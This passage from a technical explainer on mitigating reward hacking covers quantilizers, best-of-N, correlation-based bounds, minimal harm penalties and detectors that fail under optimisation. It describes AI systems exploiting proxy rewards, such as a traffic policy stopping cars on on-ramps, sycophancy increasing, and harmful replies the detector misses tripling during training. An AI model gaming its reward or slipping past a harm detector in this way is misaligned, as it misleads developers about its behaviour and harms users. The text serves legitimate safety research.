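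In a test on a 25-tile grid, one tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while quantilizing agents earned 0.67 to 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents earned 0.05 to 0.38, depending on the threshold. Quantilizing therefore helps most when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

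The results also depend on whether the agent picks actions or states at random. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state. Picking an action at random almost always leads to the corrupt state, while picking a state at random leads there only half the time. A base distribution over actions can therefore be dangerous if many actions lead to the same harm.

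### Using a known correlation

Developers who know the correlation between reward and true value can sometimes guarantee an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves this for policies that stay close to ordinary behaviour. In its traffic example, an AI that exploits the reward makes cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do.

The guarantee measures closeness with the chi-squared divergence, written χ². This is the variance, under the base distribution, of the factor by which optimisation multiplies each option's probability. A similar argument works for harm. If we measure reward and harm in standard deviations, harm equals ρ times reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with reward and has variance 1 − ρ². Optimisation can shift the average remainder by at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ², so:

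rise in harm ≤ ρ × rise in reward + √[(1 − ρ²) × χ²]

Suppose the correlation between reward and harm is −0.9 and rewards are normally distributed. Picking at random from the top half raises reward by 0.80 standard deviations, with χ² = 1, and the formula guarantees that harm falls by at least 0.28 standard deviations. For the top 1%, χ² is 99 and the formula allows harm to rise by up to 1.9 standard deviations. We can therefore use the correlation to prove that mild optimisation reduces harm, which the quantilizer limit cannot do, but it guarantees much less under strong optimisation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops this approach by training a policy for the worst case that the correlation allows.

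Other methods adjust how strongly selection favours the top score. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which searches for the strength at which true quality peaks. Without further assumptions, developers cannot find this peak from reward scores alone, so they also need some evidence about true quality.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer version of best-of-N on models that control robots. This version drew 75 candidates and made higher-scoring ones more likely to be selected, instead of always taking the top one. Moderate settings improved results when the system predicted the robot's movements inaccurately, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a more pessimistic scoring rule on school mathematics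 problems. As N grew, accuracy kept improving under this rule, but rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-N.

### The smallest penalty that prevents drift toward harm

If developers can detect harmful options, they can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each one. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops exponential reweighting from making harm more common.

Without a penalty, reweighting multiplies the odds of harm by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βR) among harmful and harmless options under the base distribution. Subtracting λ from every harmful option's reward divides m₁ by exp(βλ). The odds therefore stay at their base level when exp(βλ) = m₁/m₀, which gives:

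λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

When every harmful option scores 0.5 more than every harmless one, the penalty is 0.5 at any β, but the penalty generally depends on β. The next table uses the earlier example, in which 1% of options were harmful and their rewards averaged 0.5 lower than those of harmless options but varied twice as much.

| β | Smallest sufficient penalty | Harm without a penalty | Harm with a fixed penalty of 1 |
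|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 60% | 17% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 99.9% | 98.8% |

A developer who looked only at the reward gap of −0.5 would see no need for a penalty, and a penalty calculated for β = 1 would be too small at β = 2. The calculation has to use the strength of the actual training.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among distributions that do not raise the rate of harm, this penalty produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the result of ordinary training. It preserves the relative probabilities within the harmful and harmless groups and lowers the rate of harm only to its level before training. Harm that was already common therefore remains common unless the developer uses a larger penalty.

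For a chatbot, the exact penalty differs from prompt to prompt. Calculating each one takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new prompts. A single penalty for all prompts can keep the average rate of sycophancy at its base level, but sycophancy may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. They have not tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

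### When the detector becomes a target

The penalty works only if the detector remains accurate during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest that another language model, a small classifier or a measurement of the model's internal activity could detect agreement. All of these make mistakes, particularly when a reply supports a false belief through selective framing without stating it. As training optimises against a detector, high-scoring replies that the detector misses become more common.

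Suppose 10% of replies are harmful, each scores 1 more than a harmless reply, and the detector misses 2% of the harmful ones. If the detector were perfect, a penalty of 1 would be exactly right at β = 5.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the detector catches | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Harmful replies that the detector misses | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| All harmful replies | 10% | 30.5% |

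A developer who relied on the detector would think harm had fallen when it had tripled. Even an unlimited penalty would leave 25% of replies harmful, because the penalty has no effect on harmful replies the detector misses. Checking replies with a second method that is not used in training can reveal the problem, as long as that method does not make the same mistakes.

### What each method needs to know

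The methods require different information about how reward and harm vary together.

| Method | Information needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Average harm under the base distribution, with no negative harms | At most 1/q times the base harm |
| Best-of-N | The same | At most N times the base harm |
| Random choice of a high-reward state | A maximum for the corrupt fraction f and a minimum for the number of good states | Regret of at most 1 − (1 − √f)² |
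| Limit on χ² | The correlation between reward and harm, and the standard deviation of each | A maximum rise in harm, which can be negative |
| Smallest penalty | Which options are harmful, and the average of exp(βR) in each group | No rise in the rate of harm |

The first two methods don't require knowing which options are harmful or how they score, but they do require an upper bound on average harm under the base distribution, which random checks can provide. Estimating the harmful share from the top-ranked options is less suitable because it requires assumptions about the tails.

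Developers can also combine a detector with a quantilizer. In the example above, they could start by discarding every reply the detector flags, before any optimisation. About 0.22% of the remaining replies would be harmful, so a 0.1-quantilizer would choose a harmful one at most 2.2% of the time, however highly the harmful replies scored.
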